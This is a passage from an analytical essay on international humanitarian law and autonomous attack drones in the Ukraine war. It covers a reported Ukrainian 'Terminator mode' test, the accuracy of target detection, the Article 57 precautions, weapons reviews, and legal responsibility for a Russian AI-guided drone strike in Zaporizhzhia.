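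This argument works for a first strike on soldiers who were unhurt at launch. It is weaker when ten drones search the same ground one after another, because the first may leave a man unconscious and the second may then find him from a few metres away. The unit knew nothing about him because it had arranged to receive no information. Jamming may have left it little choice, and whether it had to keep some way of calling off an attack depends on the duty to take precautions. But the pilot's excuse that he can't see fits this case less well, because the drone had the man on camera and nobody used the view.

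Article 40 prohibits ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, and conducting hostilities on this basis. The rule forbids fighting in a way that refuses to spare people who surrender or are already helpless. It does not forbid attacks that are likely to kill everyone present, or it would outlaw many ordinary air strikes. Kokhanovskyy's description comes close to what the rule prohibits. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, in the version that Niles printed. But he was not at the test, so his words are not evidence of what the commander ordered. The same description in a commander's order would be strong evidence of a breach.

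Like Sari, the ICRC thinks using drones that cannot recognise surrender may violate this rule, depending on the circumstances. It sees the greatest danger in swarms and other large-scale use, where repeated strikes would hit soldiers already hors de combat. Using ten drones that killed "a couple of soldiers" is a borderline case, but sending hundreds over the same trenches every day would be hard to justify.

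### How the same error rate gives different results

Suppose that the drones had a detector that tried to separate fighters from civilians. All the numbers in this example are invented. The detector correctly flags 95% of fighters as targets and wrongly flags 5% of civilians, and the drones attack everyone it flags. The share of civilians among the people attacked is then

civilians × 5% ÷ (civilians × 5% + fighters × 95%).

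The table compares two areas with 100 people each. The last column shows what happens without a detector, when the drones attack everyone.

| People in the area | People the detector flags | Civilians among those flagged | Civilians among those attacked without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 fighters, 2 civilians | 93.1 fighters, 0.1 civilians | about 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 fighters, 90 civilians | 9.5 fighters, 4.5 civilians | about 32% | 90% |

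The software is equally good in both rows, and each civilian runs the same 5% risk. Yet about one victim in a thousand is a civilian in the first area, compared with nearly one in three in the second. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use in judging whether an attack is lawful unless one also knows who was in the area. In "Terminator mode", as Kokhanovskyy described it, the drone would hit civilians in proportion to their numbers there.

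Each civilian faces a greater risk when there are several drones. If ten drones each look once at the same civilian, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags him is about 40%. The true figure would be lower, because drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes.

The example so far supports the emptied zone, since even a drone with no detector does fairly little harm to civilians where there are almost none, but emptying the zone of civilians does not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers. Suppose that 10 of the 98 fighters in the first area are wounded or surrendering, and that the detector responds to uniforms. It flags 95% of them too, because they wear the same uniform as the other fighters. About 10% of the people it flags are then protected from attack, compared with 12% if the drones attack everyone. Even a detector that is excellent at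 finding soldiers therefore hardly helps the wounded and surrendering.

### How well can drones recognise people?

The best public evidence from 2026 is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, by Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues. The team included researchers from the Dutch institute TNO, the German institute Fraunhofer, and arms companies such as Rheinmetall and Kongsberg. They tested eight families of freely available recognition models, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames showed people and vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The team also gave each model extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities and tested it again.

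They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that combines how many of the real objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. The best model scored 29.3% overall. On aerial pictures, the best score was 27.1%, after the extra training. The models did worst on small objects seen from the air, which cover less than about 32 by 32 pixels, as a distant person does in a drone's camera. No model reached 10% on these objects under a stricter measure that also rewards placing the outline exactly. For people who appeared large in the picture, every model without the extra training reached at least 58%. A drone's view of a person therefore improves as it closes in, but by then it has usually begun its attack and would need to be able to call the attack off.

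These scores are not error rates, so they cannot be used in the example above. They also understate what a military system could do, as Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge. None of the models was trained on military data, and a model could score lower for leaving a tank's gun barrel out of its outline even though it had found the tank. The team concluded that training on military pictures is still essential. But several of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a drone maker could have downloaded for free around the time of the test. Nobody has said publicly which software the ten quadcopters used.

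The study had only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model can distinguish soldiers from civilians. The "vehicle" class included both battle tanks and family cars. The researchers accepted this limit because they did not intend the models for operational use. In operational use, they wrote, a human operator would have to assess the threat.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* states more confidently that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform and can reliably recognise a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands, and that some existing platforms include this. It gives no error rate for either task under battlefield conditions. Recognising a pose in a clear picture is also easier than knowing what it means. The ICRC points out that a man raising his hands and a man about to shoulder a weapon can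 look alike to a sensor. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

Darkness makes the task harder. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) covers detection in thermal and night-time images as well as ordinary ones. A thermal camera can find a person in the dark, but it shows heat and outline, so the colour of a uniform or a red cross on an armband may not be visible.

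The most relevant work on recognising the wounded comes from medicine. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps medics judge the state of casualties from a drone. It combines video of their posture and movements with heart rate and breathing data from sensors worn on the body, and it leaves the judgement to the medic. Enemy soldiers will not be wearing those sensors, so an attacking drone would have to decide whether someone is wounded from the video alone, within seconds and without a medic.

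General-purpose AI models that can interpret pictures have not solved the problem either. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three such models directed a simulated defence against hostile drones, with civilian drones mixed in as decoys. Each model mistook one kind for the other at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 took one of the three civilian drones for a hostile one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the other two. These were small, fast models identifying drones, so the result is weak evidence of how larger models would perform with people.

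Armies and their suppliers probably have better systems than the ones researchers can test. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train targeting models on 500,000 hours of video from the war, the kind of data that Liezenga and colleagues lacked. But the public figures tend to be about speed. *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, advertises the detection of Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, which does not show how often the detection is correct.

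No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often a drone's onboard software mistakes civilians for soldiers, or how often it would attack someone who is wounded or surrendering. Meanwhile, the drones are spreading. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units were using an autonomous drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 by late October 2026. "Autonomous" may mean only terminal guidance in this case.

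## What precautions would such an attack require?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists what attackers must do to spare civilians and other protected people. A unit can carry out most of these duties before launch, whether or not its drones are autonomous. The duties that remain after launch are harder to meet because, by Kokhanovskyy's account, nobody could reach the ten drones once they had started to search.

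### The duties in Article 57

The article begins with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians when planning and carrying out an operation. The greater the risk to civilians, the more care is required, according to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The commander and operators owe this duty throughout, but once the link was gone, they could do little more than watch the area by other means.

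Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilian, that they have no special protection (as ambulances do), and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids attacking them. The last check covers soldiers who have surrendered. Before launch, people can verify only the area, so only the software could check a particular man at the moment of attack. Some lawyers think that would be enough, because they read Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to perform it. The ICRC disagrees because the article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people and remain accountable for the result. This dispute hardly matters for the test, since Kokhanovskyy described no check by the software beyond recognising something as a target.

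Before launch, the same people must compare the weapons they have and choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone could have done the same job, and its pilot could have steered it away from a civilian, the unit may have been required to use it. An autonomous weapon can also be the safer choice, because a small drone that hits a trench endangers fewer bystanders than a salvo of shells. Where the attacker has good reason to expect no civilians, this duty requires little.

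The commander must also judge proportionality before launch. Article 57 forbids a decision to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and Article 51(5)(b) classes such attacks as indiscriminate. A commander normally knows the target and its surroundings when making this judgement, but in the test he would have known neither exactly. Destroying a truck full of ammunition might justify damage to a nearby house, while destroying an abandoned truck probably would not. The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful therefore also applies to proportionality.

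Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have said that the military advantage should be judged from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common aim, such as destroying several radars in one air defence system. Ten drones sent ahead of an assault on a trench line might qualify. If the test was not part of a wider operation, the civilian harm from each strike had to be weighed against the advantage from that strike alone. What the unit learned about the weapon probably does not count, because the advantage must be substantial and relatively close, and better drones are not certain to follow, or to follow soon.

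Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot can do this until shortly before impact, but in the test nobody could stop the attack once the search began.

A defender of the test could answer that nothing "became apparent" to operators who had no video, so the duty to cancel never arose. The ICRC reads the duty more broadly, saying that attackers must keep collecting information during the attack as far as is feasible and that advance instructions alone are not enough. The ICRC's reading is more convincing, because under the narrower reading an army could reduce its obligations by choosing to see less. But it doesn't settle what was feasible for this unit.

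Finally, attackers must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. Commanders would have to give the warning before launch, for example by leaflet or text message. A sector without civilians needs no warning. Near a town, a warning could keep people in their cellars during the search, but it would also alert the Russian soldiers. The need for surprise is a common reason for not giving a warning.

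Article 57 adds that an attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The unit could make that choice only when it picked the sector, because the drones selected the individual targets.

### How quickly a check goes out of date

Suppose that the unit checked the area just before launch and found no civilians. The drones reportedly took about ten minutes to arrive. A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 830 metres in that time, so somebody seen at one spot at launch could be anywhere within a circle of that radius when the search begins. The area of the circle is

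π × (speed × time)² = π × (0.83 km)² ≈ 2.2 square kilometres.

Because the time is squared, doubling the delay makes the area four times as large.

| Time since the check | Distance walked | Area in which the person could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 83 m | 0.02 km² |
| 5 minutes | 420 m | 0.5 km² |
| 10 minutes | 830 m | 2.2 km² |
| 20 minutes | 1,670 m | 8.7 km² |

The last row would apply if the drones searched for ten minutes after arriving. Nobody has said how long they really searched.

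The calculation also shows how much ground the unit would have had to check. For a hypothetical search area 500 metres square, or 0.25 square kilometres, the unit would also have to check a surrounding strip 830 metres wide to be sure that nobody could walk into the area during a ten-minute flight. In total, it would have to check about 4.1 square kilometres, about 16 times the search area.

These figures are upper limits for someone on foot. People near the front rarely walk in a straight line across open ground, and trenches, minefields and rivers block many routes. But someone in a car could cover several kilometres in ten minutes. A reconnaissance drone watching the approaches would reduce the uncertainty if the unit could still stop the attack when it saw somebody coming. Kokhanovskyy said the link was lost when the drones switched to "Terminator mode". If the operators could recall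 the drones until then, they could have kept checking the area during the flight and would have lost control only during the search.

For wounded and surrendering soldiers, whose status can change in seconds, even one minute is too long.

### Missiles and shells cannot be recalled either

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can stop after firing, including artillery shells and fire-and-forget missiles. Such a missile steers itself to the target while the soldier who fired it takes cover. If the law tolerates these weapons, the lack of a link to an operator cannot by itself make a drone attack unlawful.

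That is correct, but these weapons leave much less open at the moment of firing.

| Weapon | Place | Time until impact | Who or what it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | The point the gunners aim at, with some error | Usually about a minute or less | Whoever is near that point |
| Fire-and-forget anti-tank missile | Wherever the chosen vehicle is | Usually seconds | The vehicle the soldier locked on to |
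| The ten quadcopters, as reported | Anywhere in the search area | About ten minutes, plus the search | Whatever the software recognises as a target |

The missile's operator has seen the vehicle, and there is little time for its status to change. The gunners may not have seen anyone, but they have chosen a point to hit. If a farmer has walked to the other end of the field, the shell will probably miss him, but a searching drone might find and attack him. According to dev.ua, the drones chose targets within a given radius, so the unit limited where they could attack, though much less narrowly than a gunner does. It chose neither the target nor the exact time.

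Some older weapons are closer to those used in the test. Some loitering munitions search an area for enemy radars, which give off a distinctive signal and are military by nature. The drones near Bakhmut reportedly attacked people or a truck, which are easier to confuse with civilians and civilian vehicles. When a landmine is laid, the time of the attack and the victim are even less settled than they were with the drones. Before most states banned anti-personnel mines, they had agreed rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines may stay active. The comparison with shells and missiles therefore supports the use of a drone that attacks a chosen target within seconds of losing its link, but gives much less support to the use of one that searches for people.

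### What is feasible under jamming?

Most of the duties in Article 57 require only what is feasible. The ICRC explains this as what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Jamming is one of those circumstances, so the law does not require a commander to keep a video feed when jamming cuts every radio link over a sector.

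Jamming may make one precaution impossible and leave others open. The unit could still have watched the sector from a distance beforehand, chosen a time when few people were moving, and limited how long the drone searched. It might also have kept a channel for a "stop" signal, which needs far less data than video and so can be easier to send through jamming. Terminal guidance was another option, though it would not have helped if the pilots lost their picture several kilometres from the front.

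Jamming may not have ruled out all contact during the test. The unit later flew piloted drones to the area to check the results, so at least some drones could send pictures from there by then. The jamming may have eased, or those drones may have flown higher or used other frequencies. But if similar drones could have watched during the attack, the unit should have considered using them, along with a way to stop the attack.

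The unit was also testing a new drone, and a unit doing that can usually wait for a better day or move to an emptier sector. It can therefore take more precautions than soldiers whose trench is about to fall, who may have no time for more reconnaissance and no other weapon at hand. A shortage of time excuses many decisions at the front, but it would be a poor excuse for this attack.

Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), a booklet of recommendations for Ukraine's forces from a Swiss humanitarian organisation, is much stricter. It recommends using autonomous drones only where the unit knows how many civilians are present, can watch the area continuously and can intervene. It also recommends that a drone that loses its link automatically return to base, shut down or disarm itself. The booklet is not binding and came out after the test.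 Following it would also remove much of the military reason for autonomy, which is to keep attacking when jamming has cut the link.

The booklet's checklist for all unmanned systems is stricter still in one respect, because it requires that the operator "retains final decision on engagement". Taken literally, this requirement rules out any fully autonomous attack. But the checklist also lets a superior commander authorise a launch with points unconfirmed. A commander under pressure could use this exception to approve the kind of attack that the rest of the booklet advises against.

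### Limits that commanders can set in advance

When nobody can intervene after launch, the attacker has to rely mainly on limits set beforehand. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict the types of target, the area, duration and scale of attacks, and the situations in which forces may use autonomous weapons. Commanders can impose many of the same limits without a treaty.

A smaller area is easier to check and keep watch over. The drone must be able to locate the area's boundary, however, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the video link. A drone that has drifted 300 metres off course will search the wrong ground without its software detecting an error. The unit therefore needs a safety margin around the search area and a navigation method that works under jamming, such as comparing the camera's view with a stored map.

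A short attack leaves people less time to move or change status. The battery, which lasts perhaps half an hour in a small quadcopter, is a poor substitute for a timer because the drone may keep attacking until the power runs out, and its explosive charge can remain dangerous on the ground.

Limiting the type of target would have changed the test most. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) asked states to allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to ban weapons that people trigger. A commander could apply the first rule by loading software that responds only to tanks. This would not protect a wounded man inside a tank, but it would stop the drone from attacking people on foot. The drawback is that the drone would not attack infantry, who do much of the fighting around Bakhmut.

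Commanders can also limit the number of strikes. If each quadcopter carried a single charge, the ten drones could make at most ten strikes. As a rough comparison, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to find and attack a single object and able to destroy or deactivate itself. Ten separately launched drones are not submunitions, and Ukraine has not ratified the convention, as the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, notes. Still, the conditions show that states have treated small numbers and self-deactivation as ways to make self-guiding weapons more acceptable.

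Self-deactivation is an even older idea. In 1907, states agreed that unanchored naval mines had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The ICRC says that drones whose users cannot intervene should have an effective way to destroy or disarm themselves, and a backup that ends their autonomous operation. These mechanisms limit how long a mistake can continue, but they cannot prevent one that happens before they take effect. The ICRC therefore does not accept that technical features alone satisfy the duty to take precautions.

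None of the published accounts gives the size of the search area or mentions a time limit or self-deactivation device. The unit may have limited the area, set a time limit and used such a device.

### Weapons reviews and trials at the front

Article 36 also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review should come well before any particular attack, because the duty starts during development. An army cannot put it off until it has bought the weapon in quantity.

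The reviewer looks at how forces will normally use the weapon. For a searching drone, the reviewer would need to know what triggers an attack, how the camera performs at dusk or in rain, how jamming affects the search, and how often the software picks the wrong target. The ICRC adds that the weapon must be predictable and explainable enough for the reviewer to foresee how it will behave. A reviewer could approve a drone for use against tanks in open country but reject it for use against people in a town.

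A unit may try a weapon before anyone has reviewed it, for several reasons. Front-line units often modify drones themselves, and they may see new software as an addition to an approved drone. Developers need realistic data, and no training ground can fully reproduce conditions at the front. A successful trial can then replace a review in practice, because the unit already has a weapon that works and wants more of them. But a trial with live explosives is itself a use of the weapon, and all the ordinary rules on attacks apply to it.

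The reported test would also have given a reviewer very little evidence, since the inspection afterwards could not show mistakes that the drones narrowly avoided. Developers could collect better data more safely by flying the drones without explosives, as Sari suggested, and recording what the software would have attacked. They could also place dummies in different uniforms and poses on a training ground. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) of the UN's disarmament research institute, describes imaginary operations on land, at sea and in the air that governments can use in their reviews. The scenarios do not include legal conclusions, so each state has to reach its own.

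Software updates make it hard to say when a review is finished. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a change alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. An update could turn terminal guidance into full autonomy with no visible change to the aircraft. Even lowering the confidence score the software needs before it attacks could make it hit more civilians. Gerald Mako argued in Small Wars Journal that military institutions are used to writing the rules for hardware once and then maintaining it for years, so they are poorly prepared for a weapon that gains new abilities a week after delivery.

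Developers change their software constantly in this war, so a full legal review of every small correction would be impractical. A workable compromise would be to run each new version through the same recorded scenes and send it back to the lawyers if its choice of targets changed. The scenes would have to include wounded and surrendering soldiers, or the test would miss the most important errors.

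The scope of the review can also be unclear. The expert group in Geneva adopted a description of autonomous weapons in September. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari warned that this description might cover separate sensors and computers merely because they can help an autonomous weapon find a target. States might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon. This is a small problem for the ten quadcopters, since each reportedly carried its own software, but it would matter for drones that share information across a network.

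### What is public about Ukraine's reviews

Ukraine is bound by Article 36 and acknowledges its duty to review new weapons. In late 2024, its Ministry of Defence published a voluntary report on how Ukraine applies the law of war, with a section on the legal review of weapons. Two officers from the ministry's legal department, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, presented the report in Articles of War's *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025). They mention reviews of new weapons but do not explain who carries them out or at what stage. They describe the report as a way of demonstrating Ukraine's adherence to international law, so the report is better evidence of official policy than of what front-line units do.

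The steps that Geneva Call's booklet recommends before combat use include a review under Article 36, technical certification and a check of the emergency shutdown. For Ukraine, the review is also a treaty obligation.

More is public about how Ukraine approves and buys drones. A department responsible for the life cycle of weapons approves new models, a process known as codification, according to the defence ministry's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems*. In *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, the ministry announced changes to get products from development to the troops faster. Codification is not the same as a legal review, though the ministry could carry out both at the same stage. Faster approval leaves less time for a legal review unless the lawyers start during development.

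Testing in combat is official policy. Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a deputy defence minister, described Ukraine as a world leader in testing new technology in combat, including AI in uncrewed systems, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing*. The Ukrainian law firm Asters reports that the government has since changed its rules on buying and combat-testing innovative defence products. In March 2026 the government also approved an experimental project that gives developers of military AI access to software made by the defence ministry and by military units. Software written by one unit could therefore spread quickly to many manufacturers, so one thorough review at the start would be more useful than separate reviews later.

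Nobody appears to have published a review of the ten quadcopters or said that one took place. This is only weak evidence that there was no review, because Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews and armies usually keep them secret. The ministry's later refusal to allow full autonomy could have resulted from a review, but it could equally have been a policy decision made without one.

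## Who is responsible when an autonomous drone kills the wrong people?

A state is responsible for unlawful killings by its armed forces even if nobody can show which soldier was at fault. Punishing an individual is harder because a criminal court needs proof of what that person intended or knew. The reported test near Bakhmut is a poor case for studying this problem because the only known victims were soldiers and nobody has published any physical evidence. More is known about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

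### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a small winged aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. According to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, the head of the regional administration said on the day of the attack that it had struck the grounds of a petrol station, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. It also corrects the first account of the impact, reporting that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

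The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The report's sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise.

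The investigators inferred this from several findings described in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. A pilot was therefore very unlikely to be controlling it by radio, but an older kind of drone that flies to programmed coordinates would not transmit either. The stronger evidence came from the wreckage, where investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run recognition software. The data was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of object it would attack.

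It is less clear which drone the data came from. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, states that the drone that killed the three people exploded, whereas the analysed chips came from drones that had not. The New York Times photographed the modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Its autonomy is therefore partly inferred from similar drones used against the same city. The inference is reasonable, and the evidence is much better than that for the Ukrainian test.

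The drone was between terminal guidance and full autonomy, because people chose the petrol station and the software selected what to hit there. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The three people died because the drone hit a wall on its way to something else, and nothing suggests that the software selected them as targets.

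Russia does not appear to have responded to the report or commented on this strike, but its defence ministry has announced other attacks on petrol stations. On 30 June it said that drones had hit 25 Ukrainian stations, according to Interfax's *Минобороны РФ заявило о поражении дронами 25 украинских АЗС* (2026). On 7 July, the day after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, it announced strikes in the Donetsk region on stations and fuel tankers that it said served Ukrainian forces (reported by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti). Later that month the state outlet RT carried a ministry statement that a Geran-4 drone "in self-homing mode" had destroyed a station in the Chernihiv region. The ministry said that Ukrainian military vehicles had been refuelling at the stations it hit, and Russia would probably make the same argument about Zaporizhzhia.

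### The state that sent the drone

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which mostly reflect customary law, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their instructions. Russia could not avoid responsibility by saying that the operators had disobeyed orders or that the software had behaved unexpectedly, because the drone is equipment and the people who launched it act for the state.

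Somebody must still show that the attack broke a rule. If the station served only civilians, attacking it violated the rule of distinction, regardless of which tank or pump the software selected. If the army was refuelling there, the station may have been a military objective, and the questions would be whether the attack was proportionate and whether the attackers took the required precautions. Russia's position would still be weak, because its operators were testing an experimental system in a city in the afternoon and had apparently trained it to hit tanks of flammable gas.

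A state can be liable under Article 91 without proof that any individual soldier was at fault, but its forces must still have broken a rule, and several of the rules on attacks require only reasonable care. If an army takes every feasible precaution and a sound weapon then fails in a way that nobody could have expected, the army may have broken no rule, and the state then owes nothing. The same is true of an artillery shell with a faulty fuse.

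Compensation is also hard to collect. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, cannot hear a claim under Additional Protocol I unless Russia consents. The European Court of Human Rights can only deal with Russian acts up to September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to its convention. Victims can file claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. In December 2025 states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide those claims, but neither body can make Russia pay.

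### The person who launched it

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. The attack does not have to succeed, so if the operators knew that the petrol station was purely civilian, they committed the crime by sending the drone there, even though it hit a wall.

An operator who sincerely believed that the station was supplying the Ukrainian army would have a defence, because a mistake of fact can rule out criminal intent. Prosecutors could then charge the operator with launching an attack that would cause excessive harm to civilians. That charge is harder to prove, because the statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive and the attacker to have known that it would be.

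Article 30 defines intent and knowledge for most crimes in the statute. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This covers someone who launches a drone knowing that it will kill the civilians in front of it, even if he does not want to kill them. Whether it also covers recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is disputed. In 2014 the ICC's appeals judges, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty. On that reading, an operator who knows that the software often confuses ambulances with army trucks, but launches anyway and hopes it will not make that mistake, would probably be acquitted.

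The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo. It held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. It also convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995, partly because the rockets were too inaccurate for use in a city. Some lawyers want the ICC to take a similar approach, but it need not do so, because the tribunal was applying customary law and had no equivalent of Article 30 in its statute.

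Martić's case still helps a prosecutor because it lets a court infer from an attacker's choice of weapon that he was attacking civilians. Using a drone in a crowded street when it cannot tell civilians from combatants could therefore itself be evidence of intent, though weak evidence if the drone usually hit military targets.

Ukrainian courts may be able to go further than the ICC. Ukraine's criminal code recognises indirect intent, which covers a person who foresees a harmful result and consciously allows it without wanting it. That comes close to describing the reckless operator. Prosecutors routinely use Article 438, which punishes violations of the laws of war. After Russian drones killed two women in Zaporizhzhia on 22 June 2026, the regional prosecutor's office opened a case under that article, according to Ukrinform's *Drone attack on Zaporizhzhia kills two, wounds seven* (2026).

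### Commanders

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for it in the same way as the person who carries it out. A commander who gave no such order can also be liable, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

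Article 28 may not solve the problem of proving intent, even though its "should have known" standard is lower than the standard in Article 30. It makes a commander liable only for crimes his subordinates commit, and a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the operator lacked the necessary intent, there may be no crime for which the commander can answer, however careless he was.

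Additional Protocol I is broader because it also covers breaches that are not crimes. Article 86 makes superiors answerable for subordinates' breaches of the Protocol if they had information that should have alerted them and did not do what they feasibly could. Article 87 obliges commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. A commander whose unit launched drones without checking the target area could therefore face military discipline even if no international court could convict anybody. But discipline is up to the commander's own army, and Russia has shown little interest in punishing strikes on Ukrainian cities.

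Commanders also learn from earlier attacks. According to Meduza, Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July. A commander who had seen several of these drones miss would have found it hard to claim that another miss was unforeseeable, and would find it even harder after three deaths.

The number of launches matters too, because a person who orders many of them can be nearly certain of a result that is unlikely in any one. Take an invented figure of a 5% chance that a drone unlawfully kills somebody on each flight. The operator of a single drone can honestly expect that it won't. For a commander who orders 60 flights with independent errors, the chance of at least one such death is

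1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

He can expect about three. Courts have not settled whether this counts as awareness that deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events." Judges might require that he foresaw a particular attack and not just a statistic. But an army that tests its drones properly will know their error rate, and a commander who has read it will find it hard to claim ignorance.

### Developers and suppliers

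The people who trained the software to recognise propane tanks made one of the most important decisions in the attack. If they knew that Russian forces would use it against civilian petrol stations, a prosecutor could treat them as accomplices. This would be difficult under the Rome Statute, which requires an individual accomplice to have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who builds a general recognition program and leaves the target list to the army is less directly involved in the crime than one who wrote the list. An engineer who never checked how the software behaves near buildings cannot be prosecuted on that basis, because negligent programming is not a war crime.

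Courts have convicted suppliers who knew what their customers were doing. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two managers of the firm Tesch & Stabenow to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make mustard gas.

Nvidia told Kramer that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. The company does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers do, and according to The Insider, Nvidia said it cannot track each device after sale. Ukrainian military intelligence found another module in a Russian cruise missile and dated it to March 2025, well after the West had restricted such exports. That suggests modules still reach Russia despite the restrictions, which could matter in a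 case against a reseller who knowingly broke them, but it does not make Nvidia an accomplice to the killings. The ICC can try only people, but civil courts can hear cases against companies. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas over chips found in other Russian weapons.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible because he controls it. If the machine learns its own rules from data, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame either for some of the results.

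In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that nobody could fairly be blamed, because the programmers may have warned that the system could make such choices, the commander did not order this attack, and punishing a machine would be meaningless. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

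Someone always decides to deploy an autonomous weapon, so there is always somebody to investigate. The usual view is that this person knows, or ought to find out, what the weapon can do, and takes responsibility for the consequences by launching it. Markus Christen, a Zurich ethicist, reasoned similarly when he looked for the responsible person among those who built and launched the Ukrainian drones. But identifying the person who launched a drone does not prove that he committed a crime, as four versions of an attack on a petrol station show.

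| What the operator knew | Is the state responsible? | Can a court convict the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| The station served only civilians | Yes | Yes |
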